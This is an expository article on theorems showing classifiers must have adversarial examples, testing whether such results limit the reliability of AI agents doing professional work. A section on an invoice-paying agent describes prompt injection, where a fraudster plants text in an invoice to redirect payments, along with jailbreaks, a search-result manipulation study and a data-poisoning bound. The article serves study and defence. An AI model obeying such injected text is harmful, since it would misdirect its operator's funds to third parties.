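# Do Impossibility Results for Adversarial Robustness Limit the Reliability of AI Professionals?

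## What adversarial examples are and why they might limit AI professionals

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. For example, an image-recognition program may label a photograph correctly, then give it an absurd label after someone shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Researchers have studied this effect since 2013, mostly in programs that sort images into categories. From 2018 on, several groups proved that, under certain assumptions, every such program must have adversarial examples, however its makers train it. These theorems are impossibility results, which means they prove that no system meeting the stated conditions can have the stated property.

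The question has spread beyond image recognition because companies now give professional work to agents, which are language models that read material, call software tools and take several steps toward a goal. An AI professional is an agent that does the work of a trained professional, such as a lawyer, doctor, accountant or engineer. If every image classifier must fail on some inputs close to ones it gets right, perhaps every AI accountant must as well. In that case, further training would never make it safe to let one control a company's bank account unsupervised. Whether this follows depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

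### Distance, error and robust accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. The input is a list of numbers, and its length is the input dimension. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its dimension is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories such as cats and trucks, are 32 by 32 pixels, so their dimension is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

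Perturbation size is the distance between a changed input and the original, under a stated measure. Two measures dominate the literature. For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), the maximum change per coordinate is the largest |δᵢ|, and the Euclidean distance is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. In an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file records, gives a maximum change of about 0.004 and a Euclidean distance of about 1.52. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1 by both measures. The first change is invisible, but it is the larger of the two by the Euclidean measure, so a claim that a system withstands "small changes" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

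Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after the worst change of a given size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that every published value is an upper bound. Nobody can check all the points within the permitted distance of an image, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that survive, and a better attack may later lower that count. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist per-coordinate changes of up to 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. After more than a decade of research, an attacker can still make the most robust model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, even though the images are tiny and there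 are only ten possible answers.

Researchers also define "gets it wrong" in different ways, and the theorems don't all use the same definition. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares the definitions. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Some authors count x′ as adversarial when the prediction changes, that is, when h(x′) ≠ h(x). Others require x′ to fall in the error set, the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The two definitions agree when the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label, as is mostly the case with photographs of cats.

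Near a real boundary they come apart. Suppose a company requires a second signature on any invoice above €10,000. A flawless classifier treats €10,000.00 and €10,000.01 differently, as it should. Under the prediction-change definition that pair of invoices reveals an adversarial example. Under the error-set definition it reveals nothing, because both answers are correct. Diochnos and colleagues stress the general point: a classifier that is always right has an empty error set and hence no adversarial examples at all. A theorem about prediction changes can therefore cover even perfect classifiers, but part of what it rules out may be stability that nobody should want. A theorem about the error set has to start from a classifier that already makes some mistakes. (Measured robust accuracy uses a compromise. It compares h(x′) with the true label of the original, c(x), because nobody relabels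 the altered images.)

### The discovery and a worked example

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would change a network's answer, and found an imperceptible one for every sample they tried. Random noise caused far fewer errors. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data.

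Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. An early suspicion had been nearly the opposite, that their outputs vary too erratically between training examples. A linear classifier is enough to show the argument. It multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products plus a constant to get a score, and picks label A if the score is at least zero and label B otherwise. A change δ to the input changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If no input value may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise the score the most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|.

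Put in numbers. Let the image have 150,528 values, let every weight have size 0.01 with a mixture of signs, and let ε be 1/255. The chosen change moves the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Now let a coin toss decide, separately for each value, whether it goes up or down by 1/255. Each contribution is still 0.01/255 in size, but about half of them cancel the other half. The average movement is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

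√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both changes are the same size under either measure of distance, but the chosen one shifts the score about 388 times as much. This is because n aligned contributions add up to n units, while n contributions with random signs typically add up to only about √n. The ratio is therefore √n, which is about 388 when n is 150,528. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 is enough to move an input from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 leaves it at about 5%.

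The example makes two simplifications. It gives every weight the same size, but real weights differ, which brings the ratio under a per-coordinate limit somewhat below √n. It also assumes that the weights don't shrink as the input grows. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, likewise state the argument for weights whose average size stays constant. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the effect of the chosen change still grows like √n, while that of the random change stays constant. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when changes are measured by Euclidean distance, noise in a random direction must be about √n times as large as the smallest chosen change to flip a linear classifier's answer, whatever its weights. They extended this result to classifiers with gently curved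 boundaries. They also showed that an attacker who can choose freely only within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large image.

It is less clear how far this explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the attack direction than along random ones. This contradicts the strict version of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie within one region where the network is exactly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves observed that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input, although ordinary training may never find it. The linear case explains why adversarial examples are unsurprising in high dimensions, but showing that they are unavoidable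 requires other mathematics.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives a language-model agent its supplier invoices. The agent reads each one, compares it with the purchase order, and pays it through the company's bank if the two match. The invoices are untrusted content, meaning that neither the agent's user nor its operator wrote or checked them.

A fraudster could use a classical adversarial attack on this agent, altering a scanned invoice so slightly that a clerk notices nothing but the agent misreads the amount. A cruder method is prompt injection, in which a third party places text in material the agent reads to change what the agent does. Here the fraudster would add wording aimed at the agent to get the payment sent elsewhere. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early study of such attacks on applications built around language models. One of its demonstrations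 hid the injected text in an image. The paper distinguishes this from the classical image attack because it targets the language model rather than the part of the system that processes images.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, as when an employee talks the invoice agent into forging a backdated receipt. Usage of the term varies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology once classified jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The distinction matters to a company because it can discipline or dismiss employees who jailbreak its agent, whereas a prompt injection can arrive in an invoice from anyone.

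The usual explanation for prompt injection is that language models do not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which intruders insert commands into a database through a form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by telling the database which part of a request is command and which part is data. A language model instead receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next, whether the earlier ones came from its employer or from a stranger's invoice. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". This is an engineering judgement about how current models work, and it does not depend on any theorem about high-dimensional geometry.

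### Average and worst-case reliability

Average reliability is the share of ordinary cases that a system handles correctly. Worst-case reliability is the share it still handles correctly when someone who wants it to fail can choose or alter the input within stated limits. If the invoice agent errs on one ordinary invoice in 10,000, a company that pays 200 invoices a day will see a mistake about once every fifty working days, which is probably better than its clerks manage. But a fraudster who learns what triggers the mistake can send an invoice that triggers it every day.

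Testing on ordinary cases measures only average performance, and adding random disturbances can still miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, attacked two well-known image networks on pictures with 150,528 values each. Small, deliberately chosen changes could flip the answer on 94.2% of images for one network and 97.07% for the other. The researchers then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for the first network and 1.4% for the second ever flipped, so a tester using only random noise would have judged both networks extremely stable.

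Agents show a similar gap under a different kind of manipulation. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents answered questions by searching an invented internet. When the experimenters put one misleading article at the top of the search results, the accuracy of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%. The human trial was designed only to check that the questions could still be answered, which it confirmed, so the comparison with GPT-5 is rough. Deliberate attempts to break a system before release, known as red-teaming, come closer to measuring the worst case than ordinary tests do, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they regularly miss failures that appear after deployment.

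### The argument in four premises

The case that impossibility results limit AI professionals can now be laid out. It needs four things to be true.

1. The theorems hold for real classifiers. Every proof assumes something about how inputs are distributed. Many rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. Diochnos and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for strings of random bits, and wrote that neither it nor the other bounds known in 2018 covered the distributions that produce images or voices.

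2. They carry over to language-model agents. An agent reads text of no fixed length, for which there is no agreed measure of a small change, and it produces a series of actions where a classifier produces one label. Either someone translates the old theorems or new ones have to do the job.

3. Someone will find and use the failures in professional work. A theorem can guarantee that a harmful input exists nearby while finding it remains computationally hopeless. Finding it may also cost more than it brings in. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, complain that a model which gives way at once and a model which gives way on the tenth attempt get the same score in a test that allows ten attempts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes it a minimum requirement of security research to name a plausible system and an attacker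 with a reason to attack it. Invoice fraud passes easily. An agent that sorts a firm's own archive might not.

4. Nothing around the model prevents the harm. If the bank accepts payments only to accounts that a person has approved, a manipulated agent cannot send money to a stranger, though it could still overpay a real supplier. The NCSC recommends thinking along these lines. As The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported, the agency treats prompt injection as a residual risk to manage through design and operation, which may mean not using agents for some things.

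The first two premises are needed to show that agents must be easy to manipulate. Without them, agents might still be easy to manipulate, for the NCSC's reason or another, but better models could in principle fix that. If either of the last two premises is false, the model is still flawed, but the company doesn't lose money as a result.

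## Theorems that every classifier has adversarial examples

The linear classifier described above is easy to attack because of how it works, and a different design might not share the weakness. The theorems in this section make assumptions about the inputs rather than about how the classifier works, and they use geometry to show that nearly every input lies close to an adversarial example.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between results that follow from a classifier's ordinary mistakes and results that follow from the geometry of the problem alone. Both kinds rely on concentration of measure.

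### Concentration of measure on a sphere

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is the set of all points (x₁, …, xₙ) whose squared coordinates add up to 1. Suppose we pick a point on it at random, with every part of the surface equally likely. The n squares add up to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n, and a coordinate's size is typically about 1/√n. For a colour image with 150,528 values, that is 1/388, or 0.0026. When n is this large, x₁ almost exactly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n.

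If the first axis runs from the south pole to the north pole, x₁ is a point's height above the equator. A normal variable stays within 2.33 standard deviations of its mean 98% of the time, and 2.33/388 is 0.0060. So 98% of the sphere lies at heights between −0.0060 and 0.0060, although the poles are at −1 and 1. The choice of axis was arbitrary, so whichever point is the north pole, almost the whole sphere lies close to its equator.

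Suppose next that a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and its errors form a cap around the north pole. The cap contains every point higher than 0.0060, so it reaches almost to the equator. 99% of the sphere is higher than −0.0060, and a point at that height has to climb only 0.012 to enter the cap. So 99% of points lie within 0.012 of an error, while two random points are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. (Their squared distance is 2 minus twice the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, and that sum is nearly always close to zero.) An attacker therefore needs to move an input less than 1% of the usual distance between two inputs.

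A cap covering 1% of the Earth's surface extends about 1,280 kilometres from the north pole. To cover 99%, it would have to extend about 17,500 kilometres further, nearly to the south pole. In 150,528 dimensions, the same increase in coverage takes a widening of only 0.012, equivalent to 76 kilometres at the Earth's scale.

### Why rearranging the errors does not help

A classifier's errors need not form a cap, but the isoperimetric inequality implies that no other arrangement, even thousands of scattered fragments, would keep them away from most inputs. In its familiar form, the inequality means that a circle has the shortest border of any shape with the same area. Widening a region by a small distance adds a strip along its border, so the region with the shortest border also grows the least. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the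 version for a high-dimensional sphere, where a cap grows the least of all sets of equal probability when widened by a given distance.

So the cap is the best case for the defender. If the errors cover 1% of the sphere in any other shape, at least 99% of points still lie within 0.012 of an error.

Lowering the error rate improves robustness only slowly. If the classifier errs on one point in a million, the distance that covers 99% of the sphere grows from 0.012 to 0.018. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which no feasible test could distinguish from zero, the distance is only 0.030.

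### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used this geometry to investigate whether adversarial examples come from a flaw in how engineers design or train networks. The classifier had to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, with half the points on each. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

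Their theorem explains why. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 50% but below 100%. Then the average Euclidean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most a constant times

z(p) / √n,

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p (2.33 when p is 99%). To prove it, Gilmer and colleagues replace the error set with a cap of the same probability, which can only increase the average distance, and then work out the distance to the cap much as in the example above.

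The theorem covers every classifier with some errors, but only for points spread evenly over a sphere. The researchers trained 60 networks, in three designs of very different sizes. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that rate. Even the network with no observed errors could have gained little from having its errors arranged differently. If they made up one point in 10 million and were gathered in a single cap of the sphere, the average distance would be about 0.23, compared with the 0.18 the researchers measured. On this task, a new network design would therefore do little to increase the distance unless it also made fewer errors.

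Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that a defender can't recognise tampering by a distinctive property of the input. The same argument works in reverse, so a typical misclassified point lies close to points that the classifier gets right. The errors an attacker finds therefore look like the classifier's other errors.

### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument requires only a guarantee about how fast sets grow, not a sphere or an exact isoperimetric inequality. They use the standard concentration function α(b), which is the most probability that can remain outside a set containing at least half of the probability once that set is widened by a distance b. In a concentrated distribution, α(b) is close to zero even when b is small compared with the distance between typical inputs.

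Let ε be the classifier's error rate. The theorem has two parts:

- If ε is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
- If, in addition, α(b₂) is at most γ, then at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

Suppose the first part were false. Then at least half of all inputs would be farther than b₁ from every error. Call these inputs safe. Since they hold at least half of the probability, all but at most α(b₁) of the probability lies within b₁ of a safe input. The errors have probability ε, which is greater than α(b₁), so some error lies within b₁ of a safe input. This contradicts the definition of a safe input, so more than half of all inputs must lie within b₁ of an error. Since these inputs also hold at least half of the probability, all but at most α(b₂) of the probability lies within b₂ of one of them, and therefore within b₁ + b₂ of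 an error, which proves the second part.

Giving up the exact inequality weakens the result only slightly. On the sphere in 150,528 dimensions, this argument with a standard bound on α puts 99% of points within 0.015 of an error, compared with 0.012 from the exact calculation. It also lets the theorem cover many more distributions. Mahloujifar and colleagues list normal distributions, the solid cube and ball, random orderings of n items, and product distributions, in which each coordinate is drawn independently.

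For product distributions, the distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ. If the errors have probability ε, then the share of inputs that are more than b changes away from an error is at most

e^(−b²/n) / ε.

If a classifier has a 1% error rate on inputs with 150,528 independent coordinates, an attacker who may change 1,178 of them, or 0.8%, can turn at least 99% of inputs into errors. For strings of n random bits, a tighter calculation by Diochnos and colleagues shows that about 2.34√n changes are enough, which would be 908 here. With fewer coordinates, the attacker must be allowed to change a larger share of them. On a form with 100 independent fields, the general formula guarantees the same result only if the attacker may change 31 fields, which is hardly a small change.

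As Mahloujifar and colleagues point out, the proof applies to any unwanted event with enough probability, such as the classifier giving a particular label. If a classifier answers "approve" on 1% of the sphere, then 99% of the sphere lies within 0.012 of an input that it approves, so an attacker can choose which wrong answer to aim for. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) developed this case in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They argue that the extra change needed to reach a target label becomes negligible as the dimension grows, as long as the label is not too rare. In their experiments on image networks, the extra change was small and shrank at higher resolutions.

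The unwanted event can even be that training produces a classifier that makes a particular mistake. A training set of a million independently drawn examples is itself one input from a product distribution with a million coordinates. Suppose that 1% of such training sets would produce a classifier that misjudges one particular invoice. The formula above then implies that an attacker who sees the whole set can raise the chance of misjudging that invoice to at least 99% by replacing about 3,000 examples with correctly labelled ones. The proof requires a deterministic training procedure, one that always produces the same classifier from the same data. This application has an advantage over the others because independence is a standard assumption about training examples, whereas the pixels of a photograph are plainly not independent.

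### Classes spread over a cube

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images lie in a cube with one dimension per value. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves theorems for the cube as well as the sphere, and the theorems apply even to a perfect classifier. Their main condition is that the probability density within each class must not exceed some ceiling U, which limits how tightly the class's images pack together. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the entire cube, 2 for one spread evenly over half of it, and 1,000 for one spread evenly over a thousandth of it.

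Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and draw an image from that class. With probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either gets the image wrong already, or gives a different label to some other point of the cube within Euclidean distance ε. (The paper prints −2πε² as the exponent here, but its own lemma yields −πε², and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate it that way.)

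The proof starts from the region where the classifier gives labels other than the class's own, which fills at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, expanding this region by ε covers nearly the whole cube, so only a tiny volume of safe images remains. Because the class's density is at most U, the probability that one of its images falls in that volume is at most U times the volume.

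Suppose the correct labelling divides the cube into two halves, with each class spread evenly over its own half. Then U is 2, and the formula with ε = 1 gives 98.6%. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but a distance of 1 becomes smaller relative to the cube as that number grows. In 150,528 dimensions the cube's diagonal is 388, and changing every value by 1/255, which was invisible in the earlier example, moves an image a distance of 1.52. An invisible change can therefore move practically every image into the other class.

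The guarantee weakens rapidly when classes are less spread out. Suppose the images of a class use only half of the range at each pixel value, and are evenly spread within it. The class then occupies a fraction 1/2^150,528 of the cube, so U is 2^150,528. With that U, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182, which is more than the distance between two random points in the cube, about 158. The strength of the guarantee for real images therefore depends on how spread out they are, which has to be measured.

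The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Shafahi and colleagues proved a separate theorem for attackers who can change only a limited number of pixel values. In the example with two halves, changing about 950 of the 150,528 values is enough to affect 99% of images. The guarantee is much weaker when the limit is on how much each value can change. At 8/255, the limit in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, the formula above gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, a sharper version guarantees that about 13% of images are affected. Shafahi and colleagues found that little improvement is possible, because some sets in the cube grow that slowly under this distance. The failures of CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 therefore need another explanation.

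They also discuss ways around their theorems, such as letting the classifier answer "I don't know" on most of the cube, so that the regions with real labels are small. An attacker can still push a valid image into the "don't know" region, which disrupts the work but does not produce a confident wrong answer.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids the question of how images are distributed in the cube by assuming that they come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. Image-generating networks of the time worked this way. Each number comes from a standard normal distribution, and the generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the picture.

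Each label that a classifier gives to pictures marks out a region in the space of random numbers. Normal distributions have their own isoperimetric inequality, in which the set that grows least is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If no label accounts for more than half of the pictures, most lists of numbers are therefore a short distance from a list whose picture gets a different label. Because the generator is smooth, it multiplies distances by at most some factor L, so lists that are close together produce pictures that are close together. With probability greater than 80%, a change of size 2L is enough to alter a picture's label, while the typical picture (after rescaling) has a length of at least √(d − 1). The change is therefore small relative to the picture when d is large and L is not.

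The attacker in this proof uses only pictures that the generator can produce, so filtering out unnatural images would not help. A related theorem shows that if two classifiers agree on nearly all pictures, then most pictures have a single small change that alters both classifiers' answers. This may explain why adversarial images often fool several networks at once. Another theorem bounds the average size of the necessary change even when the generator only approximates the real distribution.

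Using a generator with latent dimension d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that for any classifier, at least a quarter of images can be made to change label by a change of 10% of the image's norm. They also attacked a network trained to resist attacks, and changes of 0.2% were enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. The theorem in principle allows a classifier fifty times as robust, so it explains only a small part of that network's weakness.

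The table lists the assumptions of the four main theorems. All four assume that the attacker knows the classifier completely and can search without limit.

| Theorem | Data | Classifier | Distance | Where the attacker may go | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two concentric spheres | Any with errors on the inner sphere | Euclidean | Anywhere on the same sphere | Errors exist nearby |
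| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Any with a large enough error rate | Whichever distance the distribution is concentrated under, such as the number of coordinates changed | Any input within range | Errors exist nearby; later work finds them for product distributions |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with a ceiling on density, on a sphere or cube | Any, even a perfect one | Distance along the sphere; on the cube, Euclidean, number of values changed or (weakly) change per value | Any point of the sphere or cube within range | Differently labelled inputs exist nearby |
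| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Any, even a perfect one | Any standard measure of length | Any picture the generator can produce | Differently labelled inputs exist nearby |

### Perfect classifiers

The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues work by expanding the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, so they do not apply to a classifier that is always right. On the concentric spheres, a classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can alter its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier for this task from data.

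Ordinary training can also produce a perfect classifier here, but not reliably. Gilmer and colleagues tried a simple network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid ended up between the two spheres in every direction, so the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but the ellipsoid did not pass between the spheres along 325 of its 500 axes, and adversarial examples remained. In another run, they started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average performance on the training objective improved, but within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples. The exemption applies only to perfect classifiers, and a classifier can make no errors in any test without being perfect.

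The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues apply to every classifier because they count any change in prediction, including correct changes like the one at the €10,000 invoice limit. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues gives an example in which almost every input is close to a boundary where the correct label changes. The correct label is A in the northern hemisphere of a high-dimensional sphere and B in the southern. A classifier that checks the sign of x₁ is right everywhere, yet for nearly every point a tiny step across the equator changes its answer.

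These theorems hold for any way of assigning labels, including the correct one, which for photographs we can take to be the labels that careful people would give. If photographs met the density condition with a low ceiling, most of them would be an invisible step away from an image that people would label differently, so a prediction that changed after such a step would not necessarily be a mistake. If people's labels are in fact stable under such steps, then photographs do not meet the condition. Fawzi and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own assumption. They argue that if small changes cannot fool human vision, then no smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural images.

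This limits how much the theorems can support the case against AI professionals. Theorems that count changed predictions cannot show that a machine must be less stable than the correct answers. Theorems that count errors can show that a fallible machine has mistakes close to almost every input, if its inputs are concentrated. But they would show the same about a fallible clerk who reads the same inputs, since the clerk also assigns labels to them.

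### Existence and search

None of the four main theorems gives an attacker a way to find the bad input. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding a neural network's nearest error is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Shafahi and colleagues list this computational difficulty as one possible way around their results. A defender might hope to rely on it the way encryption relies on hard mathematical problems.

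That hope fails for product distributions. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives an attack that finds errors in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of coordinates. The attack needs no access to the classifier's inner workings, and the share of coordinates it changes vanishes as their number grows. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) improved the bounds and extended the method to classifiers whose error rate shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of that number. Outside such distributions, the evidence that attackers can find bad inputs comes mostly from experiments. In these, attackers usually follow the direction in which the network's output changes fastest and stop at the first error they meet, which may not be the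 nearest but is often close enough to the original input.

### The survey by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin

Bastounis and colleagues review a dozen such results, all about classifiers and most with image recognition in mind. They conclude that the theory offers a plausible high-level explanation for the weaknesses seen in experiments, but acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation. They expect future theorems to rest on more realistic assumptions that are easier to check.

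In some of these results, instability is inevitable only for a given network design. For neural networks with a fixed number and size of layers, one can construct data on which every accurate network is unstable, although a larger network would be both accurate and stable. An engineer could in principle remove this instability by choosing a different network, but the proof that a stable network exists does not show how to train one.

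The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their behaviour. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that generic, unquantified demands for reliability must take the inevitability results into account. The theorems support this objection to unquantified demands better than they support pessimism. Each theorem applies to a specific distance, share of inputs and kind of data, and a classifier that is bound to be vulnerable under one distance can be safe under another. A rule that specified these things would at least let engineers work out whether any theorem prevents them from complying.

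## Whether real data meet the theorems' assumptions

The theorems about spheres, cubes and other concentrated distributions apply to photographs only if photographs are distributed similarly. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers estimate its properties from collections of images. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

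### Estimating concentration from samples

The general theorem for concentrated distributions depends on how much a set of inputs grows when it is widened to include everything within a distance ε. We write h for the smallest probability a widened set can have if the original set had probability at least α. If a classifier's error rate is at least α, then at least a share h of all inputs lie within ε of an error. The theorem therefore rules out robust classification at that error rate when h is close to 1, but it rules out very little when h is barely larger than α.

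Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate h from samples. They search only among simple shapes, and count the sample images inside each shape before and after widening it. Each candidate error set is everything outside a limited number of boxes for per-coordinate changes, or a union of balls for Euclidean changes. They keep the shapes simple because a flexible shape can fit the gaps between the sample images and look robust on those images alone. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results did not carry over to new images. For boxes and balls, they proved that the best value in the samples converges to h as the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together.

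Finding the best arrangement of boxes is hard, so their program approximates it by putting boxes around dense clusters of similar images and treating everything outside as the error set. They then test that set on images the program did not use to find it. The table compares the sets they found with the most robust networks of the time.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Network's errors, before and under attack | Best error set found, before and after widening |
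|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 per coordinate | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
| MNIST | 1.5 Euclidean | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per coordinate | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

Apart from sampling error, a search like this can only overestimate h, because the program may have missed a better set. So in the last row, concentration can force a classifier with this error rate to fail on at most about 29% of CIFAR-10 images. The network failed on 53%, so something other than concentration must account for the difference. A network seemed to be near its theoretical limit only in the first row.

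That limit was much too pessimistic. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among sets that lie on one side of a flat boundary. They first tested this method and the older one on artificial data from a 784-dimensional normal distribution, where they could calculate the right answer. A set with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95%. Their search found a set that grew to 26.37%, while the best set from the older method grew to 89.75%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they found a set that grew from 5.22% to only 6.28%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the best set grew from 1.25% to 1.75%.

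An example with brightness suggests why photographs behave so differently from the evenly filled cube. Suppose a classifier errs on the darkest 5% of CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 3,072 values, and an attacker may make a change of Euclidean length 0.5. The attacker can lower every value by 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. If the values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, average brightness would vary little between images, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, and the attack would raise the share of misclassified images from 5% to about 53%. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be light or dark together, so average brightness varies much more. If its standard deviation were 0.12, for example, the same attack would raise the share to only 5.8%. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set of real CIFAR-10 images that grows by a similar amount, from 5.14% to 5.83%, for a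 Euclidean change of 0.49.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' failures on these image sets. Their measurements support this conclusion, but they don't show that anyone can train a robust classifier. A classifier that erred only on the set they found would have to classify every other image correctly.

### Where trained classifiers make their mistakes

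A set that widens slowly may also be an implausible place for errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give the example of two classes that form two round clouds of points. The error set that widens least lies at the end of one cloud farthest from the other class, where the points are easiest to classify and no sensible learning method would get them wrong.

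Zhang and Evans therefore allowed only error sets made up of sufficiently ambiguous images. They used an existing dataset that records the labels many people gave each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's uncertainty score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% say "cat", the official label, and 20% say "dog", the score is 0.5. The score averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the most robust networks got wrong.

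With a minimum average score of 0.17 and an error rate of at least 8%, the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, and the most robust one in Bunzel's comparison now reaches 75%. The 82% comes from the best set that a search program found and is not a proven maximum, so a better search could raise it. Prescott and colleagues similarly raised the earlier ceiling from about 82% to 94% by using flat boundaries.

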